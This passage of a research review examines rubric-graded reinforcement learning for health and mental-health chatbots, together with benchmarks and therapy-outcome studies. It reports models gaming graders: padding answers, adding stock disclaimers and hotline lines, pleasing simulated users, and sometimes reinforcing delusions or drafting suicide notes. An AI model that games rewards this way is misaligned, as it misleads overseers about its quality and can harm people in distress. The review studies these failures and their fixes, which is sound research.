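A grader that applies the rubric correctly will still reward the wrong things if the rubric does. To look for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong grader against the untrained model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 86% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78% when it judged without the rubric.

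The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric. The team repeated this on HealthBench questions, which they had not used for training.

| Quality | Original questions, before and after training | HealthBench questions, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
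| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

The panel that judged "without the rubric" still followed instructions, which defined the five qualities and required it to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. In effect, the panel applied a different rubric that was unusually hard on long answers. No people made these comparisons, so how much weight the 78% deserves depends on whether one agrees with those instructions. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss than the fall in conciseness, since a patient may not mind a long answer if it is accurate.

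The damage was smaller on the HealthBench questions, where the panel preferred the untrained model in 57% of comparisons, excluding ties. The paper connects this with HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics, but the model never trained on those rubrics and the panel didn't use them for these ratings. The smaller drop must therefore come from the questions themselves, and it doesn't show that training on a physician-written rubric would do less harm.

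Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the damage comes from the balance between presence-based and absence-based criteria. In the machine-written rubrics they used, presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones only 8.6%, compared with 76.1% and 22.5% in HealthBench. Suppose a rubric has ten one-point criteria, nine that name facts to include and one that requires the answer to contain nothing false. A short, accurate answer that covers four of the facts scores 5 out of 10. A longer answer that covers seven facts but adds three false statements scores 7, because it loses only one point however many false statements it contains.

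The trained model behaved much like this. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. It met 42.5% of presence-based criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while its score on absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. As it met more presence-based criteria, its answers contained more claims and more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The model probably made more false claims because it said more, not because it became more careless. These are correlations, and the team did not test whether training on a rebalanced rubric would fix the problem.

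A stronger grader also reduces this damage but doesn't eliminate it. In the medical runs, overall quality judged without the rubric fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### Changing what the rubric rewards

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding more prohibitions as a next step, but clinicians who can list what a good reply should contain still can't foresee every way a reply might become misleading, bloated or glib. Meta's team, for example, wrote its criterion against self-evaluation only after seeing the model evaluate itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training starts, to complement fixes made during training.

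Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that the rubric needs to be right mainly about the best responses. If training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal probability of each response is its original probability multiplied by e^(reward ÷ β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000 for a response that scores 1.0 and about 150 for one that scores 0.5. A scoring mistake among the top responses therefore does far more damage than the same mistake among poor ones.

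The researchers scored a pool of strong answers with the current rubric, then had GPT-4.1 write criteria that distinguished the two highest-scoring answers. They repeated this with the new rubric. On health questions, models trained on the initial rubrics began to lose quality after about 60 steps. The decline began after about 160 steps when the rubrics had been refined on four pairs of strong and varied answers. The HealthBench score rose from 0.300 to 0.351.

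Grading with the refined rubrics identified the better of two high-quality answers only 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as wrong. Refinement delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. The method still suits clinicians, who would probably learn more about a rubric's gaps by comparing two good replies and writing down what separates them than by comparing a good reply with a bad one.

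In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon revise the rubric as training proceeds. After each stage, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model often fails, and a language model rewrites criteria that have proved too loosely worded. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". The method accepts a rewrite only if it makes the grader agree more closely with a panel of reference models on held-out responses and a separate review finds that the meaning hasn't changed.

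For Qwen3-4B, *MetaRubric* reports accuracy on the hardest HealthBench questions of 13.0 with its full method, 10.6 with ordinary GRPO, and 9.9 with the rubric's wording and weights both frozen. These differences favor revising the rubric, but Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that does not revise it, reached 13.3. Across the three text models tested, Dr. GRPO achieved at least 70% of the full method's improvement. Each result also comes from a single training run.

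A model trained from scratch on the final rubric scored 9.0, barely above the untrained model's 8.8. Fan and Yoon conclude that the sequence of revisions matters, not just the final text. This makes it harder for a developer to rely on clinicians' approval. The method rewrote or relabelled 45% of HealthBench's physician-written criteria at least once, so clinicians who approved the original rubric would have approved only part of what the model learned from.Nor could the developer simply have them approve the final rubric and then reuse it, since training on that rubric alone barely improved the score.

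*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compares rubric exploitation to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of one list of criteria instead of what the list was meant to describe. A standard way to reduce overfitting is to leave out random parts of the system during training, and Yang and colleagues do this with the rubric. At each step they drop a random share of the criteria before calculating the reward. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so comparisons between them stay fair. On average this leaves the direction of training unchanged, but it adds noise where a response's lead depends on a single criterion, so a trick that satisfies only one criterion is rewarded less reliably.

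In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored Qwen3-8B's answers to the hardest HealthBench questions.

| Training method | Best score at any step | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| About 30% of criteria dropped | 30.9% | 29.2% |
| About 50% of criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
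| Extra weight on criteria that separate the responses | 31.0% | 27.0% |

Dropping criteria from the rubric (dropout) slows the decline but hardly raises the peak. The training grader's scores for the model trained on the full rubric kept rising to the end, reaching 72%. Even with half the criteria dropped, GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude rejected 37% of all criteria, compared with 40% without dropout. Dropout helped more on science questions, where the average late in training rose from 50.4% to 57.4%. Putting extra weight on the criteria that best separate the responses did worse than making no change, possibly because the model was learning to game those criteria.

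When several criteria reward nearly the same thing, dropping them individually usually leaves at least one in place. For example, if three criteria reward mentioning a crisis line and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a unit. In wellbeing training, though, a ban on encouraging self-harm would also go unscored half the time. Developers would probably want to exempt such criteria from dropping, but nobody has tested this.

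*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) trains models on one class of criteria at a time, such as accuracy, so that easy points for completeness can't hide poor accuracy. HealthBench scores were 0.01 to 0.03 higher than with the usual weighted sum, but the study doesn't measure whether models exploited the grader. Its Qwen3-14B model scored 0.788 with a Qwen grader, while the best chatbot that Flathers and colleagues tested on HealthBench's mental health conversations scored 0.627. The questions and scoring were not identical, but exploiting the grader would also give a small model such a high score.

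### Stopping before the decline

Yang and colleagues' figures suggest that stopping training at the right moment may work better than dropout. The full rubric's best score, 31.2%, is higher than the late average for any dropout rate. But that moment is hard to recognise without running a strong grader at every check. The training reward doesn't help identify it, because it was highest at or near the last check in all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs.

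Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second grader, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric into the model's own instructions, have it write ten responses to each question, and then calculate how likely the model would have been to write the same responses without seeing the rubric:

gap = average over responses of [log p(response, given the question) − log p(response, given the question and the rubric)], per token

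The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write if given the rubric. In the runs with the weak grader, the gap stopped closing in mid-training, around when the panel's score stopped rising. In all four runs, the gap reached its best point within 100 steps of when the panel's score did, and the correlation between the two measures was at least 0.91.

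For the three sizes of model trained with the weak medical grader, stopping at the gap's best point would have given a panel score at most 0.13 percentage points below the highest, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points below for stopping when the training reward peaked. The method takes few resources and seems to work, but the gain is small. It also relies on the rubric being complete, because a model that had perfectly learned an incomplete rubric would have a gap of zero.

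In these checks, even the untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when its instructions included the rubric, while the best score from training without it there was 0.38. A chatbot in use can't be given a rubric written for one question, but it could be given a general one. A developer with a single shared rubric for conversations about distress should probably try putting it in the chatbot's instructions before training on it. The chatbot's answers would still reflect any gaps in the rubric.

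### What exploitation might look like in conversations about wellbeing

Everything in this part is inference. The models in the experiments above had at most 32 billion parameters, except for the much larger Llama 4 Maverick. The experiments mostly used medical, science or general questions, often with machine-written rubrics, and most trained each configuration only once. Language models supplied nearly all the independent judgements, and no distressed person took part.

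Safety disclaimers are the closest measured parallel to a routine list of hotlines. In the medical run with the strong grader, the model met 60.4% of criteria for disclaimers such as advice to see a doctor, up from 25.6%, the largest rise for any kind of criterion. Yet the panel's safety rating fell from 5.76 to 5.61. On HealthBench's criteria, the rise was smaller, from 45% to 56%, and the safety rating barely changed. If a wellbeing rubric gives points for naming a crisis line, a model can earn them most easily by naming one in every reply, even when the user has just written that the line didn't help. DistressBench, a test of released chatbots, may offer a real-world parallel.

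Formulaic sympathy could spread the same way. A criterion such as "validates the user's feelings" is easy to meet with one stock opening sentence. The blessings in Wang and colleagues' testbed suggest that a model might learn this early, because warm phrases already accompany good replies about distress. Huang and colleagues try to prevent this by defining emotional empathy as helping users feel accepted without exaggerated or formulaic displays. But a grader that reads one reply at a time can't detect that the same sentence opens thousands of others. Once every reply in a group contains the sentence, it no longer affects which reply scores higher, so GRPO doesn't train the model to drop it. Counting repeated phrases across the training log would be a simple check that doesn't require clinicians.

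Some researchers train models without a rubric. *RLVER* (2025) trains a model for emotional support using a simulated user's emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100 and changes after every reply, as the reward. It presents this as a way around reward hacking. Huang and colleagues later compared the trained model with the original, using GPT-5.5 as the grader. The score rose from 32 to 65 on a test built around the same kind of simulated user, stayed at 32 on a test of emotional intelligence, and fell from 23 to 19 on EMPA. With a DeepSeek grader, however, the EMPA score rose from 15 to 26. The model may have learned mostly how to please the simulator, a milder version of what Williams and Carroll saw when they trained models on simulated users' approval.

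## Developers' reports and independent tests of released models

The models in the training experiments were mostly small and open, and few people in distress talk to them. The companies that make widely used chatbots publish test scores but much less about training. Those scores, and outsiders' tests of the same chatbots, can show whether responses have improved, but not that rubrics and graders caused the improvement, because each release changes many things at once.

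### One update measured three ways

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with the one from 15 August. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI measured the change with automated tests, clinicians' ratings and estimates from live conversations.

| Area | Automated tests: share failed, August GPT-5 and update | Clinicians: undesired responses, compared with GPT-4o | Live traffic: responses short of the guides, compared with August GPT-5 |
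|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 73% → 8% (89% fewer) | 39% fewer (677 responses) | 65% fewer |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% → 9% (61% fewer) | 52% fewer (630 responses) | 65% fewer |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% → 3% (94% fewer) | 42% fewer (507 responses) | About 80% fewer |

The percentages in a row don't measure the same change, because the clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o and the automated tests compared it with the August GPT-5. On psychosis and mania, the update failed 8% of the automated tests. If that were 39% fewer failures than GPT-4o, the reduction the clinicians found, then GPT-4o would have failed about 13% of them, while the August GPT-5 failed 73%. For emotional reliance, the same calculation gives 5% for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-5. It is far more likely that the tests and the clinicians used different scales than that GPT-5 was many times worse than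 the model it replaced.

One likely reason is the choice of conversations. OpenAI picked the automated test cases because they were likely to provoke bad responses, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use. It doesn't say which model's bad responses it meant. If it chose conversations on which the August version had failed, almost any other model would have done better on them, even one that was no better overall.

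Disagreement among the clinicians probably also shrank the improvement they reported. They gave the same verdict on 71% to 77% of responses, though as explained earlier, raw agreement means little without knowing how often they objected. If each clinician misjudged 15% of responses at random, two clinicians would agree about 75% of the time. With that error rate, if the true share of undesirable responses fell from 40% to 10%, a fall of three-quarters, the clinicians would report a fall from 43% to 22%, or about half. An automated grader that made fewer random errors would report a larger improvement from the same responses.

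The tests also apply a different standard. A response fails if it doesn't fully comply with OpenAI's written guides, which the company also used to teach the model, while the clinicians judged whether a response was desirable. If the model had learned the guides better than the clinical reasoning behind them, it would show a very large gain on the tests and a moderate one with clinicians, as it does in two of the three rows. Self-harm fits this explanation less well because the two gains are close. The August version already passed 77% of the self-harm tests, so OpenAI's earlier work on suicide may already have produced part of the improvement, which only a comparison with GPT-4o would include.

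Live traffic is closest to what users experience, but it is the hardest to measure. OpenAI estimates that about one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a million messages, a detector that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the rest would find 90 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms. A comparison between August and October would then be reliable only if the detector made the same kinds of mistakes in both months. OpenAI acknowledges the false alarms but doesn't explain who or what judged the responses. If a grader applying the same guides judged them, the live estimates are not a separate check on the automated tests. For self-harm, the 65% also includes the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI introduced alongside the model.

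All nine figures still point the same way, and the clinicians' ratings don't depend on a grader, so it is reasonable to believe the responses improved. The size of the improvement is much less certain. OpenAI warns that its guides and measuring tools change, so later figures may not be comparable with these.

More than 170 clinicians contributed, from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. They wrote ideal responses, analysed the model's responses, rated the safety of different models, and gave general advice. OpenAI calls the raters independent, but it doesn't say whether the people who wrote ideal responses also did any of the rating. A clinician who helped define a good response would probably recognise one more readily than an outsider.

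Clinicians helped write both OpenAI's standard and the psychosis criteria that Reese and colleagues tested, but the two would probably grade the same reply differently. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, and the model replies that "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." OpenAI presents this as a good response because it is kind but doesn't affirm the belief. It would probably lose credit under the criteria that Reese and colleagues tested, because a reply fails them if it questions a delusion.

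### What companies disclose about rewards

OpenAI confirmed in its announcement that its guides helped to teach the model and that it trained the model further to reduce unsafe responses. It didn't say how it used the guides in training. The model could have imitated the clinicians' ideal responses, learned from pairs of better and worse responses, or received rewards from a grader that applied the guides.

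The table's 92% pass rate on psychosis and mania deserves less trust if OpenAI used the same grader to reward the model during training. The score would then come from the grader the model was trained to satisfy, which was the weakest kind of evidence in the experiments described earlier.

Other companies' public statements are even shorter. In replies to Axios' *Study* (2026), Anthropic mentioned "expert-informed training" and classifiers that recognise signs of crisis and show the user sources of support. Google referred to a "research-backed approach". Readers can't tell from these phrases whether experts wrote a rubric, or whether a grader applied it during training. Google and Meta have both published research in which graders supplied rewards, for psychiatric interviews and for following complicated instructions, but that research doesn't establish how either company trains its public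 chatbot to respond to distress.

Much more is public about testing. Flathers and colleagues note that HealthBench is now the core of health testing in reports on new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A benchmark can shape a model even if it is never used as a reward in training. If a team builds ten candidate versions and releases the one with the highest score, it selects for whatever the grader credits, including answers it credits by mistake. This has a far weaker effect than training with the grader, which influences every step, but it favors the same behavior.

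### MentalHealthBench

OpenAI published a mental health benchmark on 23 September 2026. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes it as an open set of realistic conversations built with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. The company argues that most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies and applied broad criteria fixed in advance, so they missed most of what people bring to a chatbot, such as a difficult relationship, everyday stress or worry about somebody else.

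DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a weak source because it is an automatically generated news brief, reports that the benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations and 5,262 weighted criteria. The conversations cover 19 languages and include teenagers, adults and carers as users, and the experts came from 22 countries. Those figures give an average of about 4.3 criteria per conversation, less than half as many as in HealthBench. A short rubric offers fewer easy points, but each decision by the grader has a larger effect on the score. With four equally weighted criteria, one wrong decision changes a conversation's score by 25 percentage points.

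The wider range of conversations helps in judging whether chatbots benefit users, because most users who talk about their wellbeing are not in danger. It also makes the criteria harder to write. Clinicians can usually agree that a chatbot should ask a suicidal person about their safety, but how far it should take sides in an argument between spouses depends more on each clinician's outlook.

OpenAI already uses MentalHealthBench in its release process. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report from October, has separate sections for HealthBench, MentalHealthBench and tests in which simulated users try to provoke bad responses. Because the benchmark is open, outsiders can inspect it, but any developer can also train on it, deliberately or by accident. A rising score would then be weaker evidence of how a model handles conversations outside the benchmark.

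### An outside check on newer models

In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, published a test of 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. They came from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Transluce created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them designed as difficult cases. It generated more than 50,000 conversations of around 20 messages each, or about four for each pairing of user and variant.

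Automated graders then looked for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined and validated with more than 30 clinical experts. Seven have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other seven are less clear-cut, and Transluce added them after noticing them during the work.

The newer models did much better. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped the user reach other people. They still reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The measure differs from OpenAI's, but a rate of at least 69% for GPT-4o makes the 13% implied by combining OpenAI's figures look even less plausible.

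Transluce needed help from the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic searched real chats and shared anonymised patterns, which Transluce used to make its simulated users more lifelike. Transluce also signed legal agreements with both companies and with Google DeepMind. It has published a template of those agreements, the transcripts, the rubrics and more than a million of the graders' results. Anyone can therefore check the graders by having clinicians re-rate a sample, which is impossible with OpenAI's internal tests.

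The remaining failures often arise when the model treats the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models will usually write a story about suicide when asked, even when details suggest that the character is the user. In a few cases they helped to draft farewell notes. A rubric for emotional conversations could easily miss these failures because the user asks for writing rather than support. Transluce identified creative writing as a relevant behaviour only during the evaluation. Similarly, the developers in the study by Shankar and colleagues wanted new criteria after they had seen the outputs.

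According to Axios, the evaluation also found that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same response. A model may urge the user to seek support and then supply the farewell note. A rubric that adds up points would give such a reply credit for its helpful part, as with Response A in the invented example. Mixed replies don't prove that any company trained its model with such a rubric. Older models more often produced the harmful material with no safety message, so a mixed reply may be a partial improvement.

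Most outside tests use a model's API, the connection for software developers, while most people use an app, which may add hidden instructions, filters or a banner with a crisis line. With special access from three companies, Transluce compared the two and found that, banners aside, the apps were not generally safer. Tests through the API therefore seem a fair guide to what current models write in the apps. The companies had already removed GPT-4o and its contemporaries from their apps, so Transluce could test those models only through the API, and people who used them in the apps may have seen somewhat different behaviour.

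### Risk that builds slowly

Independent tests of long conversations have produced different results. The company Mpathic tested six leading models in conversations about suicide and eating disorders, and Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when risk was subtle or emerged over a long exchange. A few months later, *K-Bench* (2026) concluded that current models can do remarkably well when risk emerges gradually, over as many as 20 turns. Its conversations also covered domestic violence and substance misuse, and its developers compared their simulated patients with real people's conversations with AI. OpenAI reported more than 95% reliability for its October 2025 update in long conversations chosen for their difficulty.

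Newer models could explain some of the difference, and so could different definitions of success. OpenAI's test of long conversations involved requests for instructions for suicide or self-harm. A model could refuse these requests just as firmly throughout a long conversation while becoming increasingly flattering.

Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) give some evidence of that second kind of failure in *DistressBench*. They supplemented the benchmark with 20 conversations of roughly 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers tried to make one small Gemini model fail. The testers recorded at least one violation in 18 of the conversations. Excessive agreement occurred in 15, emotional dependency in 10 and reinforcement of psychosis in 10. Because the testers were trying to cause failures, these numbers don't estimate how often ordinary users encounter them.

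It may also be hard to tell where a long conversation goes wrong. When three clinicians rated the safety of 492 individual replies for *DistressBench*, their chance-corrected agreement was about 0.03, or almost none. They reached 0.64 when they applied specific criteria to the last reply. Rein and colleagues dropped the reply-by-reply ratings. A developer who wanted to reward each message separately for being "safe" would face the same problem.

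### Recognising distress and arranging help

Scale Labs published the benchmark on 9 October 2026. It contains 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. Each conversation has its own rubric, and the rubrics contain 6,901 criteria in total. A Gemini model drafted most of the rubrics from the clinicians' notes. The clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria, added 1,731 more, and weighted each criterion from 1 to 20. Three model graders vote on whether the chatbot's last reply meets each criterion.

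Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest of the 25 models tested, earning 88.4% of the available weight, and the median model earned 71.4%. Reference replies that the clinicians had edited earned 98.7%. The clinicians could see the rubric as they worked, so this score shows that the criteria can be met but doesn't measure how well a clinician would do without seeing them.

| What the criteria cover | Median model | Best model | Clinicians' raw agreement | Clinicians' kappa |
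|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying that the chatbot is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% | 92.8% | 0.27 |
| Steps that reduce distress | 46.0% | 74.6% | 80.9% | 0.61 |
| Specific sources of help | 70.3% | 86.6% | 89.5% | 0.77 |
| Recognising the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% | 75.1% | 0.33 |
| Compassion without flattery | 85.2% | 96.9% | 79.7% | 0.46 |
| No harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% | 84.4% | 0.39 |
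| No shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% | 85.9% | 0.21 |

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising a crisis, it missed at least one criterion about sources of help. This is the result that attracted attention, and Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, summarised it as chatbots being good at spotting distress but frequently failing to refer users to resources.

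That summary overstates the failure. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations in the gap and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help. In 77%, the model named a crisis line or emergency service. It typically gave a general referral but left out something specific the clinician wanted, such as a particular service or safety step. Only 5.5% offered no route, which works out at about 2% of all conversations in which the model had fully recognised the crisis. Another 12.5% offered one earlier but not in the last reply, the only one the graders score, although the person may still have had that information.

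The other half of the summary is also too simple. Across all models and repeat runs, about 53,500 conversations had criteria for both recognition and help. The models met every recognition criterion in 36,337 of these conversations and missed at least one in the other 17,000 or so, which is more than the 12,824 conversations in the gap. Some of those misses may be technicalities. The clinicians agreed least about recognition, and Rein and colleagues attribute this to the unsettled question of whether a reply must name the user's distress or can show understanding through its advice. For example, a reply that asks about the pills in a user's drawer might fail because it never uses the word "suicide".

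The referrals look much as they would if models had learned that naming a hotline earns credit. But the benchmark doesn't show how the models acquired the habit, and companies have other reasons to want a hotline in every such reply. The benchmark also doesn't test apps, which could show a hotline number in a banner when the model omits it. However, the general referrals also tend to lack advice such as giving the pills to a neighbour, which a banner can't provide.

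Except for disclaimers, the results by type of criterion suggest a clinically plausible pattern, in which models are good at holding back but worse at doing something useful. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found nearly the reverse in a broader test of ten models, which showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. Their 48,540 simulated conversations covered learning, relationships and daily life as well as emotional support, which was one of the models' strengths. The models scored lowest on supporting users' own learning, where they avoided undesirable behaviour only 16.3% of the time. Companies have probably worked hardest on the obvious harms in a crisis, so a model can do well there and still encourage people to rely on it for things they could learn to do themselves.

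The way a rubric is drafted can affect its results, as the disclaimer criteria show. The drafting instructions called for one criterion in each of seven categories, including disclaimers, so every draft had a disclaimer criterion, and 669 of the 718 final rubrics still have one. Of the 25 models, 22 met between 5% and 11% of these criteria. A developer who trained on the rubrics could gain points most easily by adding one stock sentence to every reply, although the Stanford psychiatrists disagreed about whether such a sentence is needed. Rein and colleagues warn against any training on the rubrics because it would spoil them as a test, and they keep half of the conversations private.

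Models can also gain easy points through length, since longer replies to the same conversation tend to score higher (a correlation of 0.43). Muse Spark 1.2 writes a median of 747 words per reply, compared with 320 for the typical model, and a statistical adjustment for length moves it from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, since a safety plan takes words, but somebody in acute distress may not read a 747-word reply, and none of the criteria categories covers that risk.

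The graders' majority verdict agreed with individual clinicians more closely (average kappa 0.73) than clinicians agreed with one another (0.64). Rein and colleagues had chosen the best of 455 panels, which would tend to inflate the first figure, but it fell only to 0.726 when they tested the choice on conversations left out of the selection. A second panel with none of the same graders was stricter by an average of 4.5 percentage points, but ranked the 25 models almost identically.

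In a further experiment, Rein and colleagues tested 22 of the models on their own failures. They paired a reply that had missed a criterion with one that met it, and asked the model which was the better message to send. The model could usually pick out the reply that met the criterion when shown that criterion, but usually chose the other reply when it wasn't. Failures of this kind made up 85% of the weight that the models had lost, and inability to tell the replies apart explained 4%. When the missing item was a source of help, 39% of the models' explanations included an argument that leaving it out had been right.

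The 85% is probably too high. The replies that met the criteria were at first the clinicians' references, and the models chose them only 10% of the time. When another model wrote these replies instead, the models chose them 34% of the time, so part of their preference was about style. Still, the models seem to lack the clinicians' priorities more than the ability to meet them, and training on a rubric could change the models' priorities fairly easily. It is less clear whether training should change them. A model may be reasonable to leave out a hotline because the user has just said they hate hotlines, and Rein and colleagues leave it to clinicians to decide who is right.

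Even a perfect score on the criteria might not show that a reply was adequate. Rein and colleagues report only a weak link between a reply's score and clinicians' overall judgement of its adequacy, so they don't treat the score as a measure of care delivered. The clinicians largely agreed with the graders about which items a reply contained, but a reply could contain nearly all of them and still not strike a clinician as a good answer to the person who wrote.

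## Studies of whether highly rated conversations leave people better off

A clinician who judges a reply as a whole is still judging text, so the judgment, like a rubric score, is only a proxy for how the person fares afterwards. Medical researchers call this kind of proxy a surrogate, and they use quick measurements such as blood pressure in place of slow or rare outcomes such as strokes.

### When the surrogate improves and patients don't

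In the best-known failure of a surrogate, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that more patients died when they took drugs to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack. The trial tested the drugs between 1986 and 1989 with more than 1,700 patients in 27 centres. Extra heartbeats are common after a heart attack and are a warning sign, so doctors had expected that suppressing them would save lives. Doctors now avoid that class of drugs after a heart attack, or use them with extreme caution.

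Extra heartbeats can predict death because they are a sign of a damaged heart. Suppressing them doesn't repair the damage, and the drug used can cause harm that doesn't show up in a count of heartbeats. A surrogate is therefore valid only if a treatment that improves it also improves the outcome, by an amount that researchers can predict from the change in the surrogate. The treatment must also have no large effect on the outcome by any other route. A correlation between the surrogate and the outcome isn't enough to establish this, so researchers need trials that measure both. A surrogate that works for one treatment may still fail for another.

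If people do better when their counsellor asks directly about suicidal thoughts, the question itself may help them, or counsellors who ask it may also be more attentive in ways that nobody scored. In the second case, a model trained to ask the question will copy it without the attentiveness. Training can also do harm in other ways, such as by making replies too long for a distressed person to read.

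Close agreement between graders and clinicians doesn't solve this problem. The heart trial didn't fail because doctors had miscounted the heartbeats.

### What expert ratings of therapists predict

For decades, psychotherapy researchers have had experts score recorded sessions, and in many studies they also tracked whether the patients recovered. They distinguish adherence, how far a therapist uses the methods a treatment prescribes, from competence, how skilfully the therapist uses them. Adherence scales resemble presence-based criteria, while competence scales are more like the broad five-point scales on which clinicians often disagree.

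*Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) combined the results of 36 studies. The average correlation with patients' outcomes was 0.02 for therapists' adherence and 0.07 for their competence, and neither was significantly different from zero. The results varied between studies by more than chance would explain, so ratings may predict outcomes in some treatments but not others.

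A larger review, *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022), is somewhat more favourable. It covered 62 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between competence and outcomes, while adherence still showed no significant link. A therapist's patients tend to have similar results, perhaps because of the therapist's warmth and not because of any technique. In the studies that allowed for such differences between therapists, the competence correlation was only 0.03. That figure comes from seven studies with 517 patients, and its 95% interval (−0.15 to 0.21) includes 0.17, so the two results may not differ. This is therefore only weak evidence that competence ratings mostly pick up therapists' general personal qualities.

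One result in the same review favours rubrics. Treatment integrity combines adherence and competence with a check that the therapist avoided methods from outside the treatment. This makes it the closest measure in psychotherapy to a rubric with criteria for both what should be present and what should be absent. It correlated with outcome at 0.15 in ordinary analyses and at 0.23 in analyses that accounted for differences between therapists. Each figure rests on only three studies, and Power and colleagues warn that researchers define integrity inconsistently and that some never checked for outside methods.

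The strongest predictor in the group is the working alliance, meaning the bond between patient and therapist and their agreement on goals and how to pursue them. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, combined 295 studies of more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome. Only 2% of the studies found a negative correlation. The correlation for therapy over the internet was almost the same, at 0.275.

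The last column of the table shows each correlation as the chance that, of two randomly chosen patients, the one with the higher rating also has the better outcome. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The conversion assumes that ratings and outcomes both follow a bell curve.

| What the study rated | Review | Correlation with outcome | Higher-rated patient does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | Webb and colleagues | 0.02 | 51% |
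| Competence | Webb and colleagues | 0.07 | 52% |
| Adherence | Power and colleagues | 0.06 | 52% |
| Competence | Power and colleagues | 0.17 | 55% |
| Competence, allowing for therapist differences | Power and colleagues | 0.03 | 51% |
| Integrity | Power and colleagues | 0.15 | 55% |
| Integrity, allowing for therapist differences | Power and colleagues | 0.23 | 57% |
| Working alliance | Flückiger and colleagues | 0.278 | 59% |

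Even the therapeutic alliance only weakly predicts benefit in individual cases. A training algorithm that preferred the higher-rated of two conversations would choose the less beneficial one about four times in ten, even if the grader made no mistakes.

Averages across all treatments may understate how well a rubric written for one specific problem predicts improvement. *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* found that competence strongly predicted how much patients improved, with a standardised coefficient of 0.79, while the coefficient for adherence was 0.02. Power and colleagues likewise found that the link between competence and outcome was strongest in treatment for anxiety disorders, but it was negative in treatment for substance use. If the same holds for chatbots, a rubric for skilled cognitive therapy might predict benefit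 for someone with social anxiety but not for someone with a drinking problem.

### Why the alliance would make a risky reward

A developer who wanted to reward the alliance after reading the table would have trouble measuring it. Flückiger and colleagues describe the alliance as something that develops between two people over time, so a grader that scores one reply can't measure it. The developer could try using a grader that reads whole conversations, but researchers who have studied the alliance don't agree on how to measure it. The studies in the review used 39 different measures, and even the well-established ones share less than half their variance.

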